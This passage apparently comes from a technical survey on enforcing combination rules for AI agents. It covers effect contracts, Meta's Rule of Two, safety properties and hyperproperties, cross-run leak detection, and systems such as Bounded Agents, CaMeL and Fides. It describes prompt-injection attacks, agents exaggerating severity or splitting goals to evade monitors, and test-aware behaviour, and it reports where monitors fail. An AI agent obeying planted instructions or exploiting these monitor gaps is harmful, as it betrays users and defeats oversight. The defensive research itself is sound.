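Several agents in one session can share a history only if the software checks their actions one at a time, as it must for a shared purchase limit. The prototype in *Subjects, Not Authors* keeps no history, so a planning agent could split a forbidden goal between itself and its sub-agents, and every part would pass. The paper considers a limit on how much sensitive data a session may expose, but doesn't design one.

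### Equivalent routes and effect contracts

The assistant can give the same text to an outsider by mail, through a shared link, in a calendar invitation or as a comment on a public page. Draft 1 covers only mail. The company can add the other routes to the rule, but a new tool may create another.

Zhou and Zhang propose that rules refer to what tools do. An effect contract would list what a tool operation may access, which data it may send and to whom, and what it may change in outside systems. Software could then compare the possible effects of a call with the policy before allowing it. An invented contract for the company's mail tool might look like this:

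| Part of the contract | Possible effects of sending a message |
|---|---|
| Accesses | The message, its attachments and the company address book |
| Sends | The message and attachments to the named recipients, and a copy to an outside archiving firm |
| Changes | Adds the message to the "Sent" folder, and turns attachments over 20 MB into shared links |

If the company had contracts for all its tools, it could reword draft 2 as "After reading a confidential record, disclose nothing outside the company except to the auditor." The rule would then cover mail, links and invitations. The contract also shows that the archiving firm gets a copy of everything, which the people who wrote the rule may not have known.

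A wrong contract makes the rule wrong too. The check may block permitted work if the contract lists effects the tool can't have, or allow something unauthorized if the contract omits an effect. Contracts also go out of date. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a tool starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same. Someone has to notice the change, update the contract and decide whether existing grants cover the new behaviour.

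Effect contracts are still a proposal. Zhou and Zhang suggest compiling them from developers' descriptions, code analysis and records of what the tools did. Ravindran and Deochake's experiment shows how much these sources can differ, though it covered only eight harmless tools and eight malicious versions with unchanged descriptions.

| Evidence about each tool | Tools judged correctly |
|---|---|
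| Description only | 50% |
| Also its system calls | 81% |
| Also its effects in a trial environment | 88% |
| Also its source code | 81% |

A contract that only repeats the supplier's description therefore deserves little trust. Trial runs were far more informative, but they can't show effects that the trial doesn't trigger. Checking the source code revealed one more malicious tool, but it also caused the rules to reject two harmless tools because their code could do risky things.

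### Rules that conflict

If the company bans outside mail after an agent reads confidential material but also permits a message to the auditor, the software has to decide which rule takes priority. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists ways the software around an agent can get this wrong. A user's old "always allow" may override a newer ban. A hook, a small program that runs at set points such as before a tool call, may return "allow" and cancel a ban. A skill, a package of instructions for the agent, may bypass a ban by bringing its own list of permitted tools.

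The paper says the strongest refusal should always take precedence, and it recommends testing every combination of rule, mode and hook. Its own software doesn't yet apply all refusals first.

This principle is safe, but it doesn't allow exceptions in separate rules. Draft 1 would block the auditor's copy even if another rule clearly permitted it, so the company would have to write the exception into the ban itself, as draft 2 does.

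Muruaga does allow separate exceptions when the task declared at the start explicitly includes both actions in a forbidden pair. The system then lifts that ban for the session, and the model can't change the declaration. But the exception applies to types of action, so lifting the ban for the travel report would also lift it for the resignation list. Muruaga doesn't allow such exceptions to the rules about longer sequences.

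### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

A company can also give up on precision and adopt one coarse rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on October 31, is meant to apply until software can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Until then, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
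- **C:** It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three in one session must work under supervision, such as human approval. Meta adapted the idea from a 2019 guideline for Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes that guideline as letting programmers choose at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

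Meta illustrates its rule with Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that manages an inbox. An attacker sends it a spam message with hidden instructions to forward the user's private mail. The attack needs all three properties, so removing any one prevents it. Email-Bot could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could work in a test environment without real data, which removes B. Or it could have a person check each draft before sending it to anyone other than a trusted recipient, which removes C.

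The rule is useful because it is simple. With three properties, there is only one combination to forbid, compared with thousands for 40 action types. A developer can check a design before the agent runs, without a session history or a judge. The protection also doesn't depend on recognizing an attack. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) discusses a study that tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. The researchers got past all of them, most with success rates above 90%. Willison concludes that Meta's rule is the best practical advice while no reliable defence exists.

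However, the rule prevents many useful agents from working unsupervised. An assistant that reads strangers' messages, knows its owner's correspondence and replies without asking has all three properties. So does a coding agent that reads public bug reports and changes a private project. Meta concedes that the rule fits poorly with background work, where human approval may be disruptive or ineffective. The travel assistant would need supervision too, because expense claims can include text written by strangers, such as hotel invoices.

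Some of these agents can still be used. Meta, for example, allows an agent to change its properties during a session. The agent could search the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

Another way is to split the task between two agents, as *L3M* (2026) does with bug reports. The first agent acts on the reports but never reads them. A program gives each report to a second agent, which has no project files or network access, and asks whether the report describes a particular kind of fault. The program passes only "yes", "no" or "unclear" to the first agent. A malicious report can therefore affect only which of these three words the first agent receives, which is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, per call.

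Even a one-word answer can do harm if the question is important enough. Zhou and Zhang give the example "is this draft approved for external release?" A "yes" could release confidential data, so the software must also check that whoever answers has the authority to approve the release.

Meta's original diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent with A and C can do harm even without private data, and that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change things only where nothing important is at stake, such as in an isolated test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". His definition answers the objection, but it makes B very broad, since most systems worth changing are sensitive to somebody.

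Meta's examples also tend to restrict a property rather than remove it. Its hypothetical travel agent counts as lacking property C even though it makes reservations, because a person confirms each one. Whether an agent satisfies the rule can therefore depend on how carefully that person reads the confirmation requests.

The rule also covers only the worst effects of prompt injection. An assistant that received only text the company fully trusted would lack A and satisfy the rule, but it could still compile the resignation list unasked, to be helpful. Meta says the rule doesn't sufficiently protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

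### Rules about steps and rules about outcomes

The best argument for rules about steps, such as drafts 1 and 2, is that software can apply them before anything happens, with the same result every time. An attacker can't get an exception by persuasion, and an auditor can check each decision afterwards. Muruaga's system relies mainly on such rules to prevent data theft. It blocked every attempt in four simulated settings, even though the test inserted the attacker's tool call directly, so the model had no chance to refuse.

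Judges that interpret meaning are less predictable. Hegelich and colleagues used a small language model to judge tool calls, and it blocked every attack but also refused 98.3% of the harmless calls. Larger models can do better, but they still benefit from written rules. In Ravindran and Deochake's test, a larger model judged all 20 scenarios correctly when its instructions contained explicit rules, but only 15 when it had the same facts without those rules.

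Rules about outcomes have the advantage of stating what the principal wants to prevent. Draft 4 applies to a message, a shared link and a tool that doesn't exist yet, so the company doesn't have to rewrite the rule when it replaces its mail system. Step rules also depend on outcomes. Muruaga derives them from a list of prohibited outcomes, so an outcome missing from the list will probably have no step rule. And if a wanted and an unwanted outcome require the same steps, a rule about those steps can't block the unwanted outcome without also blocking the wanted one.

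The better choice depends on what makes the result harmful. If the problem is that data reach the wrong person, a rule about recipients can prevent it without anyone judging the content. If the content itself is harmful, someone has to judge it. A step rule can still set when that review happens, for instance "After reading any calendar, hold every outgoing document until a reviewer has approved it." The company can also make the review easier by specifying the form of the result, as the grant does with its table and 200-word note.

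For the travel assistant, drafts 2 and 4 work best together. If the judge makes no mistakes, they handle four of the five acts in the table correctly. They still block the question about hotel rates, unless the assistant sends it before opening the claims.

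## Which violations can an automatic check detect?

Software can't enforce a combination rule, however well written, without the facts the rule depends on. A per-call check has only the name of a tool and the details of one request. Other checks also use the session history, or information-flow labels that show where data came from. The most thorough checks compare several runs of the same task, where a run is everything an agent does from start to finish. In the table, each check can also use everything available to the checks above it.

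| Check | What it adds | A violation it can detect | A violation it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-call check | The tool, the recipient and other details of one request | Mail to an address that isn't on the approved list | A $40 purchase that takes the month's total past $500 |
| Session history | Earlier actions on the task | That purchase | Which of two outgoing messages contains text from a private calendar |
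| Information-flow labels | The origin of the data in a request | The message with the calendar text | A choice between two harmless messages that depends on the calendar |
| Comparison of runs | What the agent does when someone changes a hidden fact | That dependence | Dependence on a fact that nobody thought to change |

More history doesn't help a check that lacks a fact about the outside world. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) simulated a security team in which two agents each had to resolve one incident before a deadline. Both needed the same escalation slot, which went to the more severe incident. Each agent's role let it change any incident, but a written record assigned each agent only one incident. A rule-based check that compared every action with this record blocked all attempts to change the other agent's incident. A language model that judged actions before they ran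 did equally well.

An agent could still delay the other agent by exaggerating the severity of its own incident, and neither check detected this. The assignment record allowed agents to change their own incidents. Kanchi had stored the correct severity of each incident, so a check with access to those values could have flagged the exaggeration. In a real security team, though, working out the correct severity may be the agent's job.

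### Violations visible in a single run

Some automatic checks follow a program's steps and stop the program before it breaks a rule. Such a check doesn't know what the program will do later, or what it would have done in other circumstances. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that it can enforce a rule exactly only if the rule is a safety property. The term "safety property" here means a rule that some bad thing never happens. Whenever a run breaks such a rule, a finite part of the run is enough to prove the violation, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo it.

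Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file, which is almost the same as draft 1 of the travel assistant's rule. The check needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file, and refuses every message from then on. A check for a spending limit works similarly but needs a running total. Access rules that depend on history are also safety properties, according to Basin et al. (2012). So is a ban on ranking employees in outgoing documents, because a single run that sends the resignation list breaks it. Comparing runs wouldn't make the list easier to recognize.

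"Every customer who pays eventually receives the service" isn't a safety property. However long a customer has waited, the service might still arrive, so no finite run proves a violation. Adding a deadline lets a check detect a violation, but not prevent it. Schneider points out that a check can stop a program but can't stop time from passing, so it can only record that someone waited too long for a resource. Similarly, a log can show that the travel report missed its deadline, but no check can make the assistant finish on time.

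### Rules about several runs

Some rules concern what a system does across many runs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls such a rule a hyperproperty, meaning a property of a set of runs. It gives the example of a service whose mean response time over all runs must stay below one second. One slow run is acceptable if the others are fast enough, so nobody can tell from a single run whether the service follows the rule.

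Many confidentiality rules are of this kind, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may print 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A restricted version always prints the secret. If the output is "1", a reader can't tell which program printed it.

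Removing some of a system's possible actions can never break a safety property, but in this example it turned a harmless program into one that leaks. Narrowing a functional grant therefore does not necessarily improve confidentiality. Researchers have since developed logics for writing rules about several runs and algorithms for checking them, as Finkbeiner (2025) describes in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*.

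### The scheduling assistant

Pandey and colleagues apply this theory to agents. They divide what a user authorizes into five conditions, and a task complies only if it meets all of them. The examples in the table are invented.

| Condition | Requirement | Example of a violation | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Actions stay within the user's task | An invitation tells the agent to forward the calendar to a stranger, and it does | The action and the task |
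| Purpose | Disclosures depend only on information that the purpose covers | The times on offer depend on why the user is busy | Two runs to compare |
| Provenance | Outputs don't draw on untrusted or separate sources in forbidden ways | The agent copies a stranger's text into an official notice | The origin of the data |
| Consent | Disclosures stay within what the user agreed to, singly and in total | The agent shares one day at a time until it has shared the whole year | A running total |
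| Delegation | An agent uses delegated authority only after confirming that it is still valid | A second agent goes on sharing after the user has withdrawn permission | The current state of the delegation |

A compositional authorization failure occurs when every step passes its own check but the result violates at least one of the five conditions. The violation may occur within one run or across several runs that each look compliant.

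The main example is a scheduling assistant that may share which slots are free but not why the others are busy. Suppose it has to find a time for a team meeting, and slots 10 and 11 are free. In one run, a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In the other run, that busy slot holds a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offers are accurate, and the user permitted both. But the choice between them depends on the interview, so someone who learns this pattern can tell when there is one.

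Information-flow labels don't solve this. The assistant sends only a free slot, which it may disclose, so there is no copied data for a label to track. Labeling everything the assistant writes after reading the reasons, as in draft 3 of the travel assistant's rule, would block almost every proposal, including honest ones.

Pandey and colleagues state the purpose condition as a comparison of two runs, t and t′:

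if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

- low(t) is the declared purpose and other inputs that aren't sensitive, such as the request for a meeting.
- hi(t) is the sensitive context that the agent may read, here the full calendar.
- D selects the part of that context which the purpose covers, here whether each slot is free.
- obs(t) is what the agent discloses.
- α selects the features of the disclosure that matter. Here these are the slots on offer, any reason given, the level of detail and the recipient.

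If two runs have the same request and the same free slots, the assistant must make the same offer in both. The example breaks this condition because the offers differ.

### Why a check of single runs can't detect the leak

Suppose a check examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. Could it flag the run in which the assistant offers slot 11?

An assistant might always offer slot 11 when slots 10 and 11 are free. It leaks nothing because it ignores the reasons for busy slots, but it can produce exactly the run that the check is examining. Flagging that run would be a false alarm against this harmless assistant. The same argument applies to slot 10 and to every other possible run. A check of single runs that never raises a false alarm must therefore pass every run, so it detects no violation of this kind.

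Under the formula, a single run always complies because the only run to compare it with is itself. This is true however the check reaches its decisions, so a more capable model wouldn't help. A person reviewing one proposal at a time would have the same difficulty.

The proof relies on a strict definition of a false alarm, which compares only what the assistant discloses in different runs. Suppose a check also reads the model's working text and finds the sentence "Avoid slot 10 because of the interview." An alarm would still be false under this definition, but most users would want it. A model may not write down everything that influenced it, though, so the absence of such a sentence is weak evidence that the interview had no influence.

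The proof also assumes that the assistant has a choice. If the user's rule is "offer the earliest free slot", software can work out the correct answer from the free slots and reject any other, so one run is enough to detect a violation. Such a rule may be the easiest solution for simple tasks, although it removes the judgment that made an agent useful.

Language models often vary their answers by chance, which makes the comparison harder. An assistant might offer slot 10 in one run and slot 11 in the next, so the auditor has to test whether the interview changes the probability of each offer. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of runs can settle this with certainty for every possible agent.

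*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) shows that detecting a difference of ε in probability takes a number of runs proportional to 1/ε². If the interview raises the chance of slot 11 from 50% to 60%, the auditor needs about 100 runs with the interview and 100 without it. If the chance rises only to 51%, the auditor needs about 10,000 of each.

### Tests with language models

Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models as judges on the scheduling example, using ten versions of the scenario with three repetitions of each. When the judges assessed one step at a time, eight of them never blocked a leaking run. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked a step in 3 of 30 leaking runs, but also in 1 of 30 harmless ones. All nine blocked an obvious violation, a message forwarded to an outsider, in 30 of 30 cases, so the judges weren't simply lenient.

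The same models did much better when shown both runs. Eight flagged the leak in all 30 cases, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17.

The proof predicts the failures, so the successes are more informative. They show that most current models can recognize the dependence when given a suitable pair of runs. However, the published results don't include harmless pairs for comparison, so a model that flagged any two different offers would also score 30 out of 30. That model would be wrong whenever the assistant had just picked a slot at random.

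In another experiment, Pandey and colleagues tested a violation that a check can detect in one run. Agents worked on a calendar task with a limit on how much they could disclose in total. Each disclosure was permitted, but together they could exceed the limit. The table gives the number of runs, out of 60, that exceeded it.

| Check | Qwen3-30B | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 0 |
| Compares each action with the task's purpose | 20 | 0 |
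| Keeps a total of what the agent has disclosed | 0 | 0 |

The difference between 22 and 20 could easily be chance. Keeping a running total stopped every violation by Qwen3-30B and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs. Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit even without a check, so whether an agent exploits a gap in the rules depends on the model.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no leak in 80 runs of a scheduling test that varied only the hidden reason for a busy slot. With 95% confidence, its leak rate in that test was at most 3.7%. The first analysis had reported a statistically significant leak, but when Pandey and colleagues read the raw answers, they found that Claude had offered the same slots under both conditions. The analysis had counted a word, and Claude's phrasing happened to differ between the conditions. Comparing runs can therefore produce false alarms if the auditor compares the wrong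 features.

They also built AL-SYNTH, a program that searches a formal model of a workflow for the shortest violation that a given check would miss. It contains no language model. In one test, it found violations of up to twelve steps in less than a tenth of a second. A company could use such a program to look for gaps in its checks before deploying an agent, but someone would first have to describe the workflow formally.

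AL-SYNTH divides violations of the five conditions into eight classes. A check that observes everything in a single run can detect seven of them, though it can't detect one of the seven without some false alarms. It can't detect the eighth, which is the class in the scheduling example. Pandey and colleagues surveyed the published designs of six systems, including CaMeL and Fides, but didn't run their code. None of these designs compares runs.

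The formal models were small and the tasks artificial, so these experiments don't show how often agents leak information this way in real offices. The person who defines D also has to decide what the purpose covers, such as whether "free/busy availability" includes the length of a busy period. If they decide wrongly, the comparison will flag permitted behaviour or miss a leak.

### What a second run is worth

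Xu measured how much a second run helps. In the test, an assistant serves several customers and tells one of them a personal detail, such as a delivery address. The monitor has to decide whether that detail came from the customer's own record or someone else's. Its score is the average of the share of leaks it blocks and the share of clean answers it lets through, so random guessing scores 50%.

No monitor of single runs can score higher than

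½ + ½ × TV(P₀, P₁)

P₀ is the distribution of clean runs and P₁ is the distribution of leaking runs. The total variation distance (TV) between them ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. If one customer's address looks just like another's, TV is 0 and the monitor can only guess. If the assistant gives a blood type when someone asks for an address, TV is 1 and a perfect score is possible.

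The formula also applies to the scheduling assistant. Suppose a check can read the calendar, and on interview days an honest assistant offers slots 10 and 11 equally often while a leaking one always offers slot 11. TV is then 0.5, so the best possible score is 75%. The check gets this score by blocking slot 11 on interview days, which stops every leak but also blocks half of the honest offers.

Language models scored well below their limit. Where TV was 1, nine models averaged 60.9%, while a 20-line program scored 100%. Adding one sentence to the instruction, which asked whether the value was the right kind for the field, raised the average of seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%. Part of the apparent limit on detection therefore came from a vague instruction.

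For leaks that look exactly like clean answers, the result depended on what else the monitors received. The table shows average scores.

| Information | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4%, when the model imagines a second run |
| Two real runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the customer's correct record | 68.2% | 100% |

Telling a model to imagine the second run didn't help. The imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, mostly because the model repeated the value it had already seen. A company therefore has to carry out the second run and tell the monitor how to compare the two runs.

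The designer of a check must also choose what to compare. When Xu's assistant could leak information either in its main answer or in a detail mentioned in passing, comparing only the main answers caught 99.7% of the leaks in main answers but 1.4% of those in passing details. Comparing everything caught 90.4% of the leaks in passing details but raised false alarms on 75.7% of clean answers, because the assistant worded its replies differently each time. Similarly, an auditor of the scheduling assistant who compares only the slots will miss a hint in the wording, but comparing the wording can produce the kind of false alarm that occurred in Claude's test.

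### Ways to deal with violations that one run doesn't show

A company could accept false alarms and, for example, hold every proposal the assistant writes after reading the reasons for busy slots. Sending those proposals to a human reviewer doesn't solve the problem, because the reviewer can't identify the leak from one proposal either.

Auditing across runs is more precise. The company copies the calendar, replaces the interview in the copy with an ordinary meeting, and gives the assistant the same request again. It must first replace the mail tool with a dummy, or the second run will send another proposal. The method works better as a periodic test than as a check on every message, because it requires running each task more than once. Xu also warns that a system that recognizes the test may behave differently.

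Companies can also search the records of past runs. Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, built an auditing agent that groups similar runs and looks for sets that are harmful only together. For example, one conversation may contain a request for a program that encrypts files, and another a request for a page demanding payment. The auditing agent found more of these sets than monitors that read runs one by one, but it still had difficulty in large collections. In one test on biological misuse, with about 100 harmless runs for each harmful one, it scored 0.142 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the monitor of single runs scored close to 0. Stored runs also differ in many ways at once, so they are less useful than a controlled pair for showing that one hidden fact changed the result.

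The most reliable remedy is to withhold context that the purpose doesn't cover. If the calendar service gives the assistant only the free slots, the times it offers can't depend on the interview, so there is no such violation to detect. When an agent needs the full calendar for other work, the company can run a second copy of the agent that receives only the free slots and writes the messages to outsiders.

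This requires an extra run and sometimes makes the assistant less considerate. Suppose the user has a funeral in the morning. An assistant that knows this might avoid offering the slot right after it, as a tactful human secretary would. That breaks the purpose condition, because the offer then depends on why the user is busy. An assistant without that information will offer the slot. The user has to decide whether the tact is worth the small disclosure.

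### Predicting whether a right can spread

Comparing runs helps find information leaks. Agents can also pass on rights, for example by creating an account or sharing a folder, so a company may want to know in advance whether a set of permitted operations could ever give someone a particular right. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no program can answer this question correctly for every system.

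In Harrison and colleagues' model, a table has a row for each user or program and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights that user or program has over the object. Commands change the table if certain rights are already present. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. A command leaks a right if it puts the right in a cell that didn't already contain it. A leak can be harmless, as when an owner shares a file, so Harrison and colleagues suggest leaving trusted users out of the table before asking whether a right can leak.

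The proof shows that such commands can imitate any computer program. Each row stands for one cell of the program's memory, the rights in it record what the cell contains, and each command carries out one step. The system leaks a chosen right exactly when the program reaches its final state. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever reach that state, so none can tell whether an arbitrary system will leak the right.

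Some restrictions make the question answerable:

| Restriction on the commands | Can a program always find the answer? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | |
| They never remove anything | No | |
| Each performs only one operation | Yes | Creating a file and making someone its owner takes two operations |
| They never create users or objects | Yes | The calculation may take impractically long |
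| They follow one particular set of rules from 1976 | Yes, quickly | The answer covers only systems with those rules |

The second row comes from Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, lecture notes on a 1978 follow-up. The last row refers to a system by Jones, Lipton and Snyder. According to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, the time needed to check it grows only in proportion to its size. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later corrected an error in the 1976 proof of how hard the case with one operation per command is.

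Harrison and colleagues cautioned that their theorem doesn't rule out proving a particular system safe. The theorem also concerns predicting violations, not detecting them. A right entering a forbidden cell is visible in a single run, so a check that controls every change to the table can refuse that change, even if nobody could have predicted the attempt.

The restriction on creating things is the most practical one for agents. The travel grant allows almost no new resources and no delegation, so a right can spread in only a few ways, and a person can probably examine them all. An agent that may create sub-agents and give them rights is closer to the general case.

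A company can also avoid the need for prediction by setting a ceiling on the agent's effects that nothing the agent does can raise. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proves that the effects then stay under the ceiling even if the agent gains new tools, memories or sub-agents. The proof assumes that the enforcing software controls every protected action, correctly judges what each action can do, and is beyond the agent's control. It also assumes that any authority the agent delegates stays under the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang state that their guarantee doesn't cover information that flows between separately permitted effects. An assistant under such a ceiling could still read about the interview and offer slot 11.

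## How well do current systems enforce such rules?

In tests, current systems enforce some functional limits almost perfectly, especially rules about who may receive data and which types of action an agent may combine. They do worse when a forbidden act resembles the task itself, and most of them also block some legitimate work. There are four main approaches:

| Approach | How it decides | Example | Main weakness |
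|---|---|---|---|
| Session history | Software compares each call, and what the agent has already done, with a list of prohibitions | Bounded Agents | Blocks tasks that need a forbidden combination |
| Information-flow labels | Software compares the labels on data with the tool and the recipient | CaMeL, Fides | Labels spread until the agent can do little |
| A model as judge | A second model reads the user's request and the proposed action | Claude Code's auto mode | Mistakes a related request for permission |
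| Human approval | A person reads each proposed action | Claude Code's manual mode | People stop reading |

Even a per-call check can stop many attacks if its policy is strict. *Before the Tool Call* describes a commercial check that compares each call with a signed list of capabilities and limits, taking a median of 53 milliseconds. The company that built it offered attackers a $5,000 bounty. Attempts to talk the agent into misbehaving succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, but all 879 attempts failed under a restrictive one. The check doesn't cover unintended side effects of permitted calls, so derived actions need another safeguard.

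### Checks against session history

In Bounded Agents, a system from August 2026, Muruaga writes an agent's four-part authority as a scope S = (R, A, D, X), for resources, action types, data classes and prohibited combinations. When one agent delegates to another, software works out the second agent's scope from the first agent's scope and the second agent's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

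When one agent delegates to another, the second agent gets only the permissions that both scopes contain, and it must obey every prohibition in either scope. If the office assistant may read claims and calendars and delegates to a helper whose role covers claims and the web, the helper may read only the claims. If the assistant's scope forbids combining "read" with "send externally" and the helper's role forbids combining "read" with "delete", both bans apply to the helper.

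Six budgets also limit the session, capping the depth of delegation, total potential damage, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, the mixing of separate domains, and computing cost. For the damage budget, each resource has a score from 0 to 1. In Muruaga's illustrative scores, a calendar entry counts 0.14 and an outside email 0.78. A second agent inherits what the first has already used, so delegating doesn't refill a budget. By default, the second agent's damage ceiling is also 30% lower. Muruaga proves that an agent can therefore never reach more than the agent that delegated to it.

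Suppose the assistant has read the expense claims and now proposes to mail a summary to an outside consultant. The software allows the call only if it passes six checks:

1. **Identity.** The assistant must belong to the chain of delegation that starts with the head of finance.
2. **Scope, history and budgets.** "Send externally" may be a permitted type of action, but the session history already contains "read", and the company has prohibited that pair. The call fails.
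3. **Context.** The call must belong to this task and the current version of the policy, so that nobody can reuse an old permission.
4. **Approval.** The software scores the call for irreversibility, potential damage and sensitivity. Above a threshold, the call needs a single-use approval for exactly this message.
5. **Evidence.** The log must be available, because the software refuses any action it can't record.
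6. **Intent.** The call must fit the task that the principal declared at the start.

All six checks together took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of trials on an idle laptop processor, not counting model or network time.

Muruaga reports 3,154 test instances, including 99 delegation chains, 1,454 scripted attacks from two public collections, and 43 variants of attacks that Muruaga designed. The rest come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while exposed to text planted to mislead them. Of the AgentDojo instances, 949 measure lost work and 609 measure security. The two groups draw on the same tasks, so the total counts some tasks twice.

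In the security test, the software inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker had taken over the model.

| Type of attack | Succeeded without the checks | Succeeded with the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money to an attacker | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records, such as calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |

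Data theft takes at least two steps, reading and sending, so a rule about combinations of steps can stop it. Manipulation may take only one step, and one that the user's own task also needs. The scripted attacks show the same difference. In one collection, the checks blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 60.4% of the 510 attempts to do harm directly still succeeded.

The checks also stopped agents from finishing some legitimate tasks. Task completion fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved the calls that needed approval, and by 13.9 points when the software refused those calls. With approvals, completion did not fall for travel tasks but fell by 13 points for messaging tasks.

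It's unclear how much of the protection requires a session history. Muruaga also tested Progent, a system that applies handwritten rules to individual tool calls. When the model wasn't compromised, neither system let an attack succeed, and Progent completed slightly more tasks. The model may have resisted many of the attacks by itself, so the comparison doesn't show what the history adds.

Muruaga's guarantee against forbidden combinations holds only within a single session, and only if the list of prohibitions is complete and the software admits calls one at a time. GAAP, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, keeps a history of disclosures across tasks, which could help with data leaks.

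### Restrictions that tighten during a task

An agent's history can also change what it may do before it sees sensitive data. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* proposes this for Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Its "Trust Ratchet" removes permissions when an agent reads protected data and never restores them during the task.

Silverlock's example is a finance agent that compares a payment processor's nightly report with two ledgers. It starts with permission to fetch the report, read the ledgers, contact the processor's support desk and post a summary to the finance team's channel. When the agent requests the report, the software holds it back, closes the connections to the processor and the support desk, and releases the report to the agent only after every enforcement point confirms the change.

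Later the agent reads a ledger note in which an attacker has planted an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, but the tool check blocks the call, and the network separately blocks any direct connection. The agent can still post its summary, which contains a status and totals in a fixed format, with no free text.

That fixed form would also prevent the resignation list, because the summary has no place for names. But the agent can't explain an unusual total in its own words, and broad restrictions will block harmless work too. Even a person can't restore a permission during the task and has to authorize a new one. Silverlock gives no test results and acknowledges that the model doesn't solve the problem of an agent shared by people with different permissions.

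### Rules written as logic

ToolGuardian, by Ravindran and Deochake, expresses combination rules in a logic language. Software describes each tool with facts such as "reads database records" and "changes an outside service", and adds facts about what the task permits. A solver then applies the rules to these facts to determine whether to refuse a call. Each refusal comes with a reason that an auditor can trace to a rule.

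With complete rules, the solver, ordinary program code and the language model all gave the correct decision in all 20 test scenarios, so on this test the content of the rules mattered more than the software applying them. The result is weak evidence about wider use, because Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios alongside the rules. The language model processed about 2,700 tokens (short pieces of text) for each decision, which the solver doesn't need to do.

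ToolGuardian's vetting of new tools also has a drawback. With all the available evidence, it rejected or restricted every harmless tool.

### Information-flow labels

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, explains the design. One model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short computer program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts details such as an address from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the plan, labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks these labels before every tool call. An instruction planted in the text can make the second model return the wrong address, but it can't change the first model's plan.

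This protection limits how agents can work. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes that CaMeL's plans can't define their own functions, and that labels disappear once a value enters a model's conversation, for instance in a summary.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe Fides, a more flexible system from Microsoft. Fides labels data for trustworthiness and confidentiality, and anything the agent derives gets the strictest combination of its sources' labels. Suppose the head of finance and the payroll clerk may read the claims, while the head of finance and the head of personnel may read the calendars. For anything based on both, the permitted readers are

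{finance, payroll} ∩ {finance, personnel} = {finance}

Fides hides untrusted text from the planning model by storing it in a variable. The model can pass the variable to a tool, or have a second model answer a question about the text in a fixed format. It can also read the text itself, but then everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted.

With suitable policies, Fides stopped every planted-instruction attack in AgentDojo. It also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same strict enforcement, or 16% more with a reasoning model. These tests used GPT-4o and o1, which are much older than today's models.

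Enforcing a functional grant takes more than stopping planted instructions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical policy for tools that send data out. The policy allows a call if every recipient is allowed to read the data, or if no untrusted text influenced the decision to send. An assistant that compiled the resignation list unprompted, using only trusted company records, would satisfy this policy.

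### What labels cost

According to Kolluri and colleagues, label systems have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They consider the usual comparison unfair because it gives the label system no human help but assumes that a person approves every action an undefended agent proposes. When they counted the approvals an agent needs instead, a basic label system completed as many tasks with up to 1.5 times fewer approvals, because software could clear many calls by itself.

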